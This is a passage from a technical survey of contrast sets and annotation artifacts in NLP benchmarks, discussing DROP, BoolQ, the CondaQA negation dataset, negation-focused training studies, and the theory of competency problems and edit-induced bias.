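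UnifiedQA lost 21.5 points on ROPES, but an annotation artifact in ROPES didn't cause the drop, because the model had no chance to learn the habits of the ROPES writers. A likely cause is the model's knowledge about the world. Some edits, such as the one about plant hormones, made the background passage false, so a model that answers from memory gets the original question right and the edited one wrong, whether or not it has trained on ROPES. The drop is still a real failure of reading comprehension, since the people in the human test lost only three points.

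The rise on DROP is harder to interpret. UnifiedQA had little training in arithmetic, and its scores were low throughout. Some edits replaced "How many" with "Which", and a model trained on SQuAD is better at finding names than at calculating. We therefore can't tell from UnifiedQA's scores whether the edits were harder for MTMSN, which could do arithmetic.

### Had the models overfit to artifacts?

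Gardner and colleagues put "overfit" in quotation marks because they use it more broadly than usual, to mean that the models had learned patterns that hold in the dataset but are not part of the task. The word usually describes a model that does well on its training items and badly on new items from the same source. The 2020 models did well on such new items, or at least as well as expected, but badly on slightly different ones.

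Tests that use no edited answers confirm that such patterns were available. Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran MTMSN and other models on the DROP questions that require numbers or comparisons. MTMSN scored 78 F1 on the normal questions and still about 50 when they shuffled the words of each question. A person could also reconstruct many of the questions from the shuffled words, so this result is not as bad as it sounds. A more informative test gave the model only the first five words of each question, such as "How many years did it". These rarely contain enough information to find the answer, but MTMSN scored about 22.

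They also replaced the passage with an unrelated one. On comparison questions, MTMSN kept 56% of its correct answers. These questions usually name both options, so a model guessing between them would keep about half, and we can conclude little about MTMSN from this result. The evidence is much stronger against NAQANet, an older model that kept 98% of its correct answers and so hardly used the passage.

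*Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* describes a model that answered 50.7% of Quoref's development questions correctly when given only the sentence most similar to the question. On questions made from an ordinary collection of texts with marked references, the figure was 9.9%. Another version that never saw the question still got 21.5% of Quoref right. Many Quoref questions therefore don't require the reader to connect a name with a distant pronoun, but the edits that insert sentences between the two increase that distance.

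These experiments show that the models could have used artifacts, but not how much of each drop in score the artifacts caused. The evidence that they contributed is strongest for IMDb, where people who were as accurate as the models on the original test scored no lower on the contrast set, and for the parser, whose very low consistency is hard to explain otherwise. On DROP, the breakdown by kind and the five-word test both indicate artifacts, though the choice of pivots probably caused much of the drop. On Quoref, artifacts and extra difficulty seem to have contributed about equally.

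BoolQ also offers some evidence that difficulty was not the only cause of the fall. When Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on crowd-edited questions as well as the original ones, its accuracy on the expert edits rose from 71.1% to 76.4%, while its accuracy on the original test set stayed about the same (85.5%). The questions were no easier, so at least five points of the fall depended on the training data.

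The ROPES and MC-TACO models did not have high scores that artifacts could have inflated, so "overfit" is the wrong description of them. MC-TACO's consistency of 8.0% is a little higher than independent errors would produce, and Johnson and Marasović calculated a relative consistency of 95.2% for it. The simplest reading is that the model was bad at the task and did worse on the edited questions for reasons that nobody has separated.

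### Stronger fine-tuned models

The models in the 2020 experiment soon fell behind. In the UnifiedQA paper from the same year, Khashabi and colleagues listed best published scores of 89.1 on DROP and 86.1 on Quoref, so MTMSN and XLNet-QA were only loosely "near" the best. If their scores fell on the contrast sets because of weaknesses particular to that generation of models, better models' scores should fall less.

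On DROP, they lost somewhat less. *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (2022) gives these F1 scores:

| Model | DROP test set | Edited questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 73.3 | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| T5-large | 77.1 | 53.4 | 23.7 |
| T5-3B | 82.1 | 61.8 | 20.3 |
| T5-3B with extra training | 86.5 | 66.8 | 19.7 |

The researchers fine-tuned BART and T5, two general language models, on DROP. The extra training in the last row came before this fine-tuning and used about 525,000 questions with artificial passages. A program wrote each passage so that a model could not skip a reasoning step and still find the answer. It also added facts that would give a different answer to a slightly changed question, for instance about another player in another quarter. A model that relied on the shortcuts contrast sets are meant to expose would therefore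 tend to answer these questions wrongly.

This training raised the score on the edited questions by 5.0 points and the score on the ordinary test set by 4.4, so the fall between the two stayed at about 20 points. We would expect this if much of the fall came from harder pivots, which remain harder however a model is trained. Models with similar scores on the test set can also differ on the edited questions. BART-large with the same extra training scored 80.7 on the test set, less than a point above MTMSN, but 61.8 on the edited questions, where MTMSN had scored 54.2.

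On BoolQ, the fall shrank considerably as models grew. Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022), in *UnifiedQA-v2*, tested five sizes of two versions of UnifiedQA. The first version trained on BoolQ but not on edited questions. The second also trained on the crowd-edited BoolQ questions, so the first is the fairer comparison with 2020:

| Size | Original, first version | Edited, first version | Fall, first version | Fall, second version |
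|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77.1 | 58.1 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| Base | 82.5 | 62.2 | 20.3 | 16.1 |
| Large | 86.1 | 73.3 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| 3B | 89.3 | 75.2 | 14.1 | 9.7 |
| 11B | 90.2 | 79.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |

The large model scores the same as the 2020 RoBERTa model on the original questions and only two points higher on the edited ones. It scores less than 4 points higher than the base model on the original questions but 11 points higher on the edited ones, so held-out accuracy can hide much of the difference between two models. The edited scores are not exactly comparable with those of 2020, because the UnifiedQA paper counts 461 edited BoolQ questions instead of 339.

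The ratio of errors on the edited questions to errors on the original ones did not fall as models got bigger. It was 1.8 for the small model and 2.1 for the largest. Wrong gold labels could produce this pattern, because they lower a good model's score by as many points as a bad model's and so make up a larger share of the good model's errors. Nobody has measured how well people do on the expert BoolQ edits, so we don't know how far above 80% a model could score.

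Models scored higher on ROPES when they trained on closely related questions together. *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (2021) introduced training methods that compare a model's scores for the answers to several similar questions, so that it learns which answer belongs to which question. According to Johnson and Marasović, a T5 model trained in the usual way got 65.7% of the questions in ROPES's development set exactly right and passed 52.1% of the groups. With one of the new methods, it reached 76.6% and 64.7%. These groups contain contrasting questions from the original dataset, which has many like them in its training data, rather than the experts' 2020 edits. The result shows that a fine-tuned model can learn to tell similar ROPES questions apart, but not that it would do so after an expert changed the background passage.

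## Passages edited to change a negation

Gardner and colleagues added contrast sets only to the test items of existing datasets. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) built a reading-comprehension dataset, CondaQA, entirely from contrast sets. Each passage comes in four versions that differ in their use of a negation, and the same question applies to all four. The right answer changes between some versions but not others, so the dataset can test separately whether a model changes its answer when it should and whether it keeps its answer when it should.

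### Four versions of each passage

The passages come from Wikipedia, and each contains a negation, which may be a word ("not"), a phrase ("with the exception of") or part of a word (the "il-" in "illegal"). Crowd workers chose one passage out of ten, since some negations are hard to undo, such as the one in "Gödel's incompleteness theorems". They then rewrote the passage in three ways. The paraphrase edit puts the negated statement into other words. The scope edit keeps the negation but changes what it applies to. The affirmative edit undoes the negation.

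*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) uses the example "He didn't go to the store, but he went to the park." A paraphrase is "He went to the park but not the store." After the scope edit, he goes to the store but not the park, and after the affirmative edit, he goes to both.

The same worker then wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement implies, and answered them for each version. About 97% of the answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". Over about seven months, 36 people produced 14,182 questions, counting each question once per version of its passage. Of these, 5,832 are for training, 1,110 for development and 7,240 for testing.

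Five people then answered every development and test question, and the researchers kept a question only if at least four of them agreed. This removed almost all questions with the answer "don't know", so the researchers checked those themselves and put some back. In total they discarded 1,160 test questions, or about one in seven. All four versions remained for 1,402 test groups, and the consistency scores (the share of groups with no wrong answer) cover only these.

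Although Gardner is one of its authors, CondaQA departs from the 2020 advice by using crowd workers instead of experts to make the edits, and by including the same kinds of edit in the training set as in the test set. A model can therefore be trained on edited passages before it is tested.

### One question worked through

Rezaei and Blanco give one complete group as an example. The passage reports that 33% of a university's faculty belong to certain national academies. The question is whether most of the faculty at any school other than Rockefeller University are members of the National Academy of Science or Engineering.

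| Version | What the passage states | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% are members, the highest share anywhere with the exception of Rockefeller | no |
| Paraphrase edit | 33% are members, the highest share anywhere other than Rockefeller | no |
| Scope edit | 33% are not members | yes |
| Affirmative edit | 33% are members, the highest share anywhere, including Rockefeller | no |

In the original, no school apart from Rockefeller can have a share above 33%, so none has a majority and the answer is "no". The paraphrase leaves this unchanged. After the scope edit, 67% of this university's own faculty are members, so the answer becomes "yes", although some of the 67% could belong only to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which the passage also counts. The affirmative edit brings Rockefeller under the 33% limit as well, but the question excludes Rockefeller, so the answer is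 still "no".

A program that always answers "no" gets three of these four right but fails the group. To pass, a model has to keep its answer for two of the edits and change it for the third, and it can't tell from the type of edit which one changes the answer. Across the dataset, scope edits change the answer for 70.6% of the questions, and affirmative edits change it for 77.7%.

The affirmative edits also guard against a shortcut. In another group, the passage describes the making of a Martin Scorsese film, and the question is whether the writers could have tailored a part to Joe Pesci's screen charisma. The answer is "no" if Pesci had not yet become famous and "yes" if he had. If every passage contained a negation, a model might learn to answer "no" to such questions without understanding what the negation applied to. That model would answer incorrectly when the passage says Pesci was already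 famous.

### Scores without the passage

Ravichander and colleagues trained several models that never saw the passage, to find out how well they could do using only patterns in the questions and answers. The table compares these models with the best model of 2022 and with people.

| | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer ("no") | 47.75 | 1.35 |
| Question only | 52.32 | 11.80 |
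| Question and type of edit | 53.85 | 12.44 |
| Question and negation word or phrase | 56.79 | 14.89 |
| UnifiedQA-v2 (3B), fine-tuned on CondaQA | 73.26 | 42.18 |
| People | 91.94 | 81.58 |

Always answering "no" is right almost half the time but passes only about 19 of the 1,402 groups. The question-only model gets the same input for all four versions of a passage, so it must give the same answer each time and can pass a group only if the correct answer never changes. It passes 11.80% of the groups, which suggests that the correct answer stays the same in at least one group in nine. These groups test only whether a model keeps its answer when the passage is edited.

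Ravichander and colleagues consider consistency more reliable than accuracy, partly because models without a passage score so low on it. Consistency does make those models' failure more obvious. But the gap between people and the best model, UnifiedQA-v2, grows from 19 points in accuracy to 39 in consistency partly because the range between always answering "no" and human performance is wider for consistency. If always answering "no" counts as 0 and human performance as 100, UnifiedQA-v2 scores 58 on accuracy and 51 on consistency.

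The human accuracy is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of the five people agreed. They compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other four, so human accuracy on each of these questions had to be 80% or 100%. The questions are clear to most readers, but one person answering the unfiltered collection would probably score lower.

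Awkward wording could also reveal which passages had been edited. To check this, Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT to identify which of the four versions a passage was. It was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 25.65% for always choosing the most common type. When it had to distinguish originals from only one kind of edit, its accuracy was 53.95% for paraphrases and 55.27% for scope edits, each a few points above the majority baseline. Its accuracy was 63.25% for affirmative edits, where the missing negation is a clue. The edited passages were also about as predictable to the language model GPT as the originals were.

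Even the baseline that was given the type of edit was only 1.5 points more accurate than the question-only model. A slight ability to recognise edits is therefore unlikely to explain the much higher scores of models that read the passage.

### Staying put and moving

Ravichander and colleagues examined scope edits in cases where UnifiedQA-v2 had answered correctly for the original passage. The model was right again 91.03% of the time when the edit left the answer unchanged, but only 63.23% of the time when the edit changed the answer.

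A model that ignored the edits would have scored 100% and 0%. UnifiedQA-v2 must therefore have changed its answer in at least 63% of the cases where it should have, and it also did so in about 9% of the cases where it shouldn't have. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the model is not sensitive to changes of scope. That seems too strong, because the model responded to most of the edits that mattered, although it missed more than a third of them.

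Nearly all answers are "yes" or "no", so a model that detects that the answer must change usually has only one alternative left. The 63.23% therefore mainly measures how often the model detects this. If the answers were names or numbers, the model would also have to find the new answer.

The consistency scores for single edits show the same weakness. Each counts how often a model is right on both the original and one edited version:

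| Edit | Accuracy on edited version | Both right if errors were independent | Both right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 74.23 | 56 | 72.80 |
| Scope | 69.42 | 52 | 55.68 |
| Affirmative | 71.43 | 54 | 57.22 |

The third column multiplies the accuracy on the edited version by the 75.53% that UnifiedQA-v2 scored on the originals. These accuracies cover the whole test set, while the last column covers only the complete groups, so small differences mean little. A correct answer on the original makes a correct answer on the paraphrase much more likely, but hardly affects the chances on the other two versions. For those two, differences in passage difficulty and the model's repetition of its first answer have opposite effects, which probably cancel out.

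Ravichander and colleagues report one figure for affirmative edits that is inconsistent with the others. They found that UnifiedQA-v2 changed its answer in only 43.52% of the 1,080 pairs in which undoing the negation changes the right answer. If that is correct and 77.7% of affirmative edits change the right answer, the model could have been right on both versions at most 56% of the time, even with no other errors. The reported score is 57.22%, so the scope results are safer evidence.

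InstructGPT, an OpenAI model given only eight or nine examples from CondaQA in its prompt, was less accurate on edits that usually change the answer. It was right on 67.99% of the originals and 70.63% of the paraphrases, but only 53.37% after scope edits and 51.84% after affirmative edits. When it was also told to reason step by step, its consistency rose from 20.30% to 27.28%, and most of the improvement was on these two kinds of edit.

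Training on CondaQA's thousands of edited passages raised the consistency of UnifiedQA-v2 (3B) from 34.91% to 42.18%. The 11B version reached 40.02% without this training, so training the smaller model helped only slightly more than using the larger one.

### A low baseline

Researchers have since tried to improve these scores by training models specifically on negation. Many of these experiments use RoBERTa-large, which scored 54.08% in the 2022 paper, with a consistency of 13.64%. That is slightly worse than the model that saw only the question and the negation. Rezaei and Blanco (2024), in *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, traced the low score to the original team stopping after ten epochs, or passes through the training data. When they trained the same model for 18 epochs, it scored 64.9%, with a consistency of 29.6%. Comparing later methods with the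 undertrained model makes their improvements look about 11 points larger.

Their own method gives the model an extra sentence that restates the negated one without a negation, for instance by replacing "completely uninhabited" with "vacant". Accuracy rose to 67.1% and consistency to 31.4%. Repeating the negated sentence instead gave 65.2% accuracy and raised consistency to 31.1%, so the affirmative wording added 1.9 points of accuracy but only 0.3 points of consistency. These gains came even though only 64% of the paraphrases in a sample preserved the meaning.

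### Further training on negation

In a 2025 paper, Rezaei and Blanco trained BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks made from Wikipedia text before fine-tuning them on CondaQA. In the first task, the model is given one sentence and predicts whether the next will contain a negation. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by a sentence about not displaying any images. In the second, the model is given two sentences and predicts whether they belong together. The wrong pairs are made by adding a negation to the real second sentence or removing one from it. Programs can produce examples for both tasks in large numbers without human labels.

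Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, extended the first task to small language models from the Llama and Qwen families. The earlier study used only "not", "n't" and "never", while theirs covers 214 negations in more than 1.8 million examples. They divided the negations into single words, phrases and affixal negations, which use a prefix or suffix, as in "unable" or "careless". They trained each model on each type separately and on all three together.

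The table shows results on the CondaQA test set. The scores after training are for the second task in the 2025 study and for affixal negations in the 2026 study.

| Study | Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Consistency, before | Consistency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | BERT-large | 48.5 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| 2025 | RoBERTa-base | 48.2 | 57.3 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| 2025 | RoBERTa-large | 64.9 | 68.0 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
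| 2026 | BERT-large | 46.8 | 50.1 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 2026 | RoBERTa-large | 54.1 | 68.0 | 12.7 | 33.4 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | 48.6 | 50.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9 | 59.6 | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| 2026 | Qwen2 0.5B | 49.6 | 49.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

RoBERTa-large improved by 13.9 points in the 2026 study, but from the low baseline, because Tan and Blanco also fine-tuned for ten epochs. Measured against the better-trained model's 64.9%, the gain is 3.1 points, the same as in 2025.

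A control experiment by Tan and Blanco supports the smaller figure. They gave models the same amount of further training on text without negations, using the ordinary task of deciding whether one sentence follows another. RoBERTa-large still rose from 54.1% to 63.9% on CondaQA, so only about 4 points of its 14-point gain depended on negations in the training data. Tan and Blanco describe the result as a substantial degradation, which is true of the two Llama models but not of RoBERTa-large.

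RoBERTa-base's large gain in the 2025 study should also be interpreted cautiously. Before the extra training, its scores were very close to those of always answering "no" (47.75% accuracy and 1.35% consistency), so fine-tuning had probably taught it little else. The extra training may have helped it learn the basic task, which is useful but doesn't show a better grasp of negation.

The best evidence for a real effect comes from RoBERTa-large in the 2025 study, which started from a sound baseline. With both tasks together, its overall consistency reached 34.8%. Consistency rose by 2.5 points on paraphrases, 5.6 on scope edits and 4.7 on affirmative edits, so the gains were largest where the answer usually has to change. The exact sizes are uncertain because the 2024 paper reports the same baseline's affirmative consistency as 48.3%, not 45.8%, which would cut the gain on those edits by about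 half.

The Llama and Qwen models, which Tan and Blanco tested without fine-tuning on CondaQA, gained very little. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.7 points, depending on the training text, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Its consistency rose by at most half a point, or about seven groups. Llama 3.2 1B gained up to 1.5 points in accuracy, which was significant, but it still passed only about 3% of the groups. Qwen2 0.5B became slightly more accurate after training on affixal negations or phrases, but its accuracy fell to 48.4% after training on single words and to 48.9% after training on all three types.

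Tan and Blanco conclude that affixal negations are the most useful for training. They got the same ranking of negation types on CondaQA when they gave each type the same number of examples and the same number of different negations. But Llama 3.2 1B scored 52.3% after training on the smaller, balanced set of affixal examples and 50.1% after training on almost nine times as many. This suggests that details of the training matter at least as much as the type of negation.

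Unfamiliar negations are probably not the main difficulty either. The test set includes 75 negations that never occur in CondaQA's training set, and Ravichander and colleagues found that UnifiedQA-v2 (3B) did about as well on passages with those (74.38%) as on the others (73.73%). The model could apparently recognise a new negation but often failed to infer what it implied.

### Newer language models

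In addition to the small comparison of human and machine edits, Gill and colleagues tested two newer models on CondaQA's development set. Neither model had been trained on CondaQA. The table shows their scores next to the test-set scores of UnifiedQA-v2 and people.

| | Original passages | Paraphrase consistency | Scope consistency | Affirmative consistency | All four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
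| UnifiedQA-v2 (3B), fine-tuned | 75.5 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 42.2 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 69.6 | 55.5 | 56.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78.8 | 76.5 | 62.8 | 67.3 | 48.5 |
| People | – | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 81.6 |

Both models did much better when the correct answer stayed the same after an edit than when the answer changed. Llama-3.3-70B was right on roughly 97% of the paraphrases of passages it had answered correctly, but on only about 85% after affirmative edits and 80% after scope edits. Although o3-mini was trained to reason before answering, it did about as well on each kind of edit as the much smaller model from 2022.

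There appear to be no published CondaQA scores for the frontier models of 2026, so it is unclear how much of this weakness remains. Other tests of negation give mixed results. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found that Claude Sonnet 5 changed its originally correct answer in only 60.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%. But in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), several slightly older models scored 92% to 99% for consistency when short logic questions were negated. Neither test requires a model to work out what a negation implies in a whole passage.

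## Biases that editing brings in

People write the edits in a contrast set, and their habits can introduce new annotation artifacts. Ravichander and colleagues found little sign of this in CondaQA, but they mainly checked whether a model could tell edited passages from originals. *Competency Problems* (Gardner and colleagues, 2021) offers a more general theory of how collecting and editing data creates correlations between single words and answers.

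### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input, taken alone, gives any information about the label. With two labels and words as features, this means

p(y | word) = 1/2

for every word, so the answer depends entirely on how the words combine. Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but a writer can also negate it or use it sarcastically, and a competent reader allows for that. They accept that the correlation is useful for sorting reviews. In a test of understanding, however, it lets a model score well without considering the context.

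Real datasets depart from this ideal because people prefer some combinations of words and labels to others. The paper represents the preference as rejection. Imagine someone who draws reviews at random from an unbiased supply. If a review contains "amazing" but is negative, the person discards it with probability r and draws another. Out of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word, all the positive ones and a share 1 − r of the negative ones remain. The share of positive reviews among them is therefore

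p(y | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share of kept reviews that are positive is 0.5 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. When r = 0.5, the person keeps 100 positive and 50 negative reviews, so the share is 0.67. Gardner and colleagues claim only that this outcome resembles biases researchers have found in datasets, not that people actually write this way.

A share above 0.5 can also be luck, especially for a rare word. If a word occurs n times, their test counts it as an artifact only if the share exceeds

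1/2 + z / (2√n),

where a larger z makes the test stricter. Some of the 28,000 words in SNLI would look biased by chance, so the test needs a z of about 5 there. (SNLI has three labels, which changes the formula slightly.) With z = 5 and two labels, the threshold is 0.75 for a word that occurs 100 times and 0.525 for one that occurs 10,000 times. The bias of 0.67 would escape notice in the smaller dataset but be obvious in the larger one. At 10,000 occurrences, the test would even detect a person who discarded only one unexpected item in ten.

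The test detects more artifacts in a larger dataset, although the bias behind each of them is no stronger. It found far fewer artifacts in a random 24% of the SNLI training data than in the whole. Contrast sets are small, so finding no artifacts in one may only mean that the test had too little data.

The test also finds weaker artifacts than the well-known ones in SNLI. "For" and "to" have the strongest statistical link with "neutral", because they are so common that even a slight imbalance is detectable. To see whether models learn such imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI. The model gave each label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 most weakly linked. They concede that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence.

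A similar pattern appears in the parsing contrast sets. Many of their verb and preposition pairs are above or close to the threshold in the training data, which is consistent with the parser's tendency to keep the same attachment after an edit.

### What an edit does to a biased word

Whether editing removes a word's bias depends on two quantities. Edit sensitivity, s, is how often the label changed during editing, among the edited items that contain the word. The other quantity, e, is the share of these items that did not contain the word before the edit. Let p be the word's share of positive labels in the original data. The formula in the paper's proof can then be rearranged as

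p(edited) = 1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − e)(1 − 2s).

The edited data are unbiased only if one of the three factors in brackets is zero. This is the paper's Proposition 1, and it gives three possibilities:

- The original data were already unbiased (p = 1/2, or r = 0).
- The edits flip every feature (e = 1), so that every item with the word gained it during editing.
- The edits change the label half the time (s = 1/2).

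An editor can't control whether the original data were biased. Flipping every feature would mean adding each word to every item that lacked it, which Gardner and colleagues call "somewhat nonsensical" for language. They therefore recommend that edits change the label about half the time.

Most contrast sets don't follow this advice, because their edits are meant to change the label. The paper gives no numbers for this case, but they are easy to calculate. Suppose 300 reviews contain "amazing", 200 of them positive, and an editor writes one new version of each without changing that word.

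| Reviews containing "amazing" | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 200 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Edits, every label changed | 100 | 200 | 0.33 |
| Edits, half the labels changed | 150 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Originals and edits, every label changed | 300 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Originals and edits, half the labels changed | 350 | 250 | 0.58 |

If every edit changes the label, the bias reverses in the edited reviews. A program that labels every review containing "amazing" as positive is right on 67% of the originals and 33% of the edits. A program that labels them all as negative is right on 33% of the originals and 67% of the edits, so it would look quite good to anyone who checked only the edits. Both programs score 50% on the originals and edits together, and neither labels both reviews in any pair correctly.

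This reversal is partly intentional, since Gardner and colleagues wanted their 2020 edits to keep the pivot's misleading clues. But accuracy on the edited items alone is then biased against models that use the old clue, just as the original score is biased towards them. This is another reason to score the pivot and its edits together.

Pooling restores the balance only if each pivot has one edit. If each pivot had five edits that all changed the label, 700 of the 1,800 labels in the pool would be positive, a share of 0.39. Pooling also works only for words that editors leave in place. If an editor removes "amazing" from positive reviews to make them negative, and adds it to negative reviews to make them positive, the word will predict a positive label in the edits as well.

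### The check on BoolQ and IMDb

Gardner and colleagues applied their test to the expert edits of BoolQ and IMDb from the 2020 contrast sets. In BoolQ, many words in the original questions were linked to the answer "yes". After editing, the association between word and answer was within the range expected by chance for almost all words. In IMDb, the artifacts looked much the same before and after editing.

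The median edit sensitivity of the words was 0.429 for BoolQ and 1.00 for IMDb, and Gardner and colleagues use this difference to explain the result. By the formula, a sensitivity of 0.429 would reduce a share of 0.67 to 0.52 for a word that stays in place. In IMDb, every edit reversed the label, so the same word's share would fall to 0.33. A reversal can leave the overall bias unchanged, because words that used to predict praise now predict criticism, and vice versa.

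The BoolQ result is weaker than it looks because there are only 339 edited questions. Suppose a word still had a share of 0.67 after editing. Even a lenient test of that one word (z = 2.33, for a 1% false-alarm rate) would need about 49 occurrences to detect the bias. A test strict enough for testing a few hundred words (z = 4) would need 144. The questions are short, so probably only a few words like "the" and "is" occur that often. IMDb reviews are much longer, so the test has a better chance of finding artifacts in them. The two datasets' results may therefore differ partly because IMDb has more text.

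The 339 questions also come from only 70 pivots. A word that the editor did not change can recur in every question of a set, and those occurrences are not independent evidence. If the set contains both answers, they pull the word's share towards 0.5, so a few sets with a balanced mix of answers can make a word look unrelated to the answer.

The balance of answers is a simpler explanation for much of the BoolQ result. About 62% of the original questions have the answer "yes", compared with about half of the edited ones. A word with no connection to the answer would therefore appear with "yes" about 62% of the time in the originals, and a test against a baseline of 50% would count it as an artifact if it occurred often enough. This would explain why most of the original artifacts were words associated with "yes". A better balance of answers doesn't show that the edits broke the links between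 particular words and answers.

Sensitivity also varies widely between words, which the median does not show. In BoolQ, the mean sensitivity was 0.348, with a standard deviation of 0.274, and a word with a sensitivity near 0 keeps its original bias. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because a word that occurs in two edited questions can only have a sensitivity of 0, 0.5 or 1. The crowd-edited collection by Khashabi and colleagues would allow a much more precise check, since it has 17,000 questions derived from 4,000 originals.

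### Artifacts that the edits add

Proposition 1 assumes that an edit changes each word independently of the other words and of the label. Gardner and colleagues call these assumptions "very strong" and don't believe that human edits of text can meet them. They treat the result as a guideline rather than a guarantee. They revised the proposition after another researcher found an error in their original proof.

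The assumptions fail when an editor uses negation to change labels. Suppose an editor starts with sentence pairs labelled "entailment" and turns 60 of them into contradictions by inserting "not". The word then predicts contradiction every time, even if the original data were balanced, because the editor added it only to get that label. Yet the formula predicts no bias, since all 60 pairs gained the word during editing and so e = 1.

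Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers edit SNLI examples to weaken artifacts in the data, but Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the edits strengthened two well-known ones. Hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already mostly contradictions in the original data, and the proportion was even higher in the edited data. Hypotheses that shared more than 90% of their words with the premise were also labeled "entailment" more often than before.

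Joshi and He attribute this to a lack of variety in the edits. They sorted the training examples in the edited SNLI and BoolQ collections by type of edit:

| Type of edit | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a short phrase | 2,760 | 1,866 |
| Replacing single words with the same part of speech | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Only inserting words | 1,462 | 536 |
| Only deleting words | 562 | 44 |
| Changing a number or quantity | 344 | 414 |
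| Adding or removing a negation | 200 | 683 |

In these examples, the BoolQ workers almost never made an edit that only deleted words. They changed a negation in 13% of them, compared with 3% for SNLI, but these counts don't show whether negations in the edited BoolQ questions predict the answer. If workers mostly used negations to turn "yes" into "no", a negation would be a clue that the answer is "no".

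Edits made by programs can be even easier to detect. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which a model has to choose between the correct caption of an image and an edited one. Many of the editing rules produced nonsense, such as "The grass is eating the horse". On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model that judged plausibility or grammar did better than the best of 17 models that could see the image. Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write more natural captions, then selected a subset in which neither text-only model had an advantage. They left out edits that add "no" or "not" because those words alone would identify the wrong caption.

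Using a language model to check the edits can also introduce a bias. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied English and French test pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. They had language models flag doubtful pairs and compared the results with human judgements. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, ten smaller open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those flagged by the main checker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, than on the others. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random had no effect.

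The pairs that people objected to were also harder, but the gap was smaller for a single human judge (13.7 points). Apparently the checkers and the tested models tend to make the same mistakes, so the checkers remove some valid items that would have exposed those mistakes. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed. These were tests of grammar and wording, and the effect could be larger or smaller in reading comprehension. Still, agreement between language models is a poor substitute for human answers when deciding which edited questions to keep.

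### Whether "amazing" is a spurious clue

The theory treats every link between a single word and a label as spurious, including the link between "amazing" and praise. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that some links are much less suspicious than others. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive opinion, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the opinion unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A model that relies on "pizza" will probably fail with other reviewers, since some may well dislike pizza. A model that relies on "amazing" has learned part of what the word means in English, and it is hard to imagine reviewers who would use it as an insult.

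Eisenstein also shows that single words can predict labels even when nobody is biased. Suppose that positive and negative opinions are equally common and every sentence has the form "the pizza was delicious" or "the pizza wasn't disappointing". If writers negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion, sentences containing "delicious" will express a positive opinion 90% of the time. That figure falls to 50% only if writers negate half their sentences, which nobody does. So a failure on the word test doesn't prove that the collection process was faulty. A word that passes the test may still affect the label, since adding "not" would reverse an opinion even in balanced data.

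In Gardner and colleagues' parsing data, phrases with "of" after "have" almost always attach to the noun. The test flags this pattern as an artifact, but they note that it is a fact about English. Someone who knows the language has to distinguish such facts from artifacts.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a related distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model should ignore it. When a contradiction depends on the word "not", the word is necessary because nobody could determine the label without it, so a model should use it but not rely on it alone.

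A researcher can test whether a model ignores a director's name by changing the name. Testing whether a model relies too much on a necessary word is harder, because the researcher has to keep the word and change the label by editing something else, and the new wording may itself be difficult. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs in which most or all of the hypothesis's words were in the premise but the label was not "entailment". It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI, but only 56.2% of those in HANS, a challenge set whose sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI. Both tests were supposed to measure reliance on shared words, so much of the difference probably comes from those constructions. An edited question can have the same problem if the edit introduces an unfamiliar phrase.

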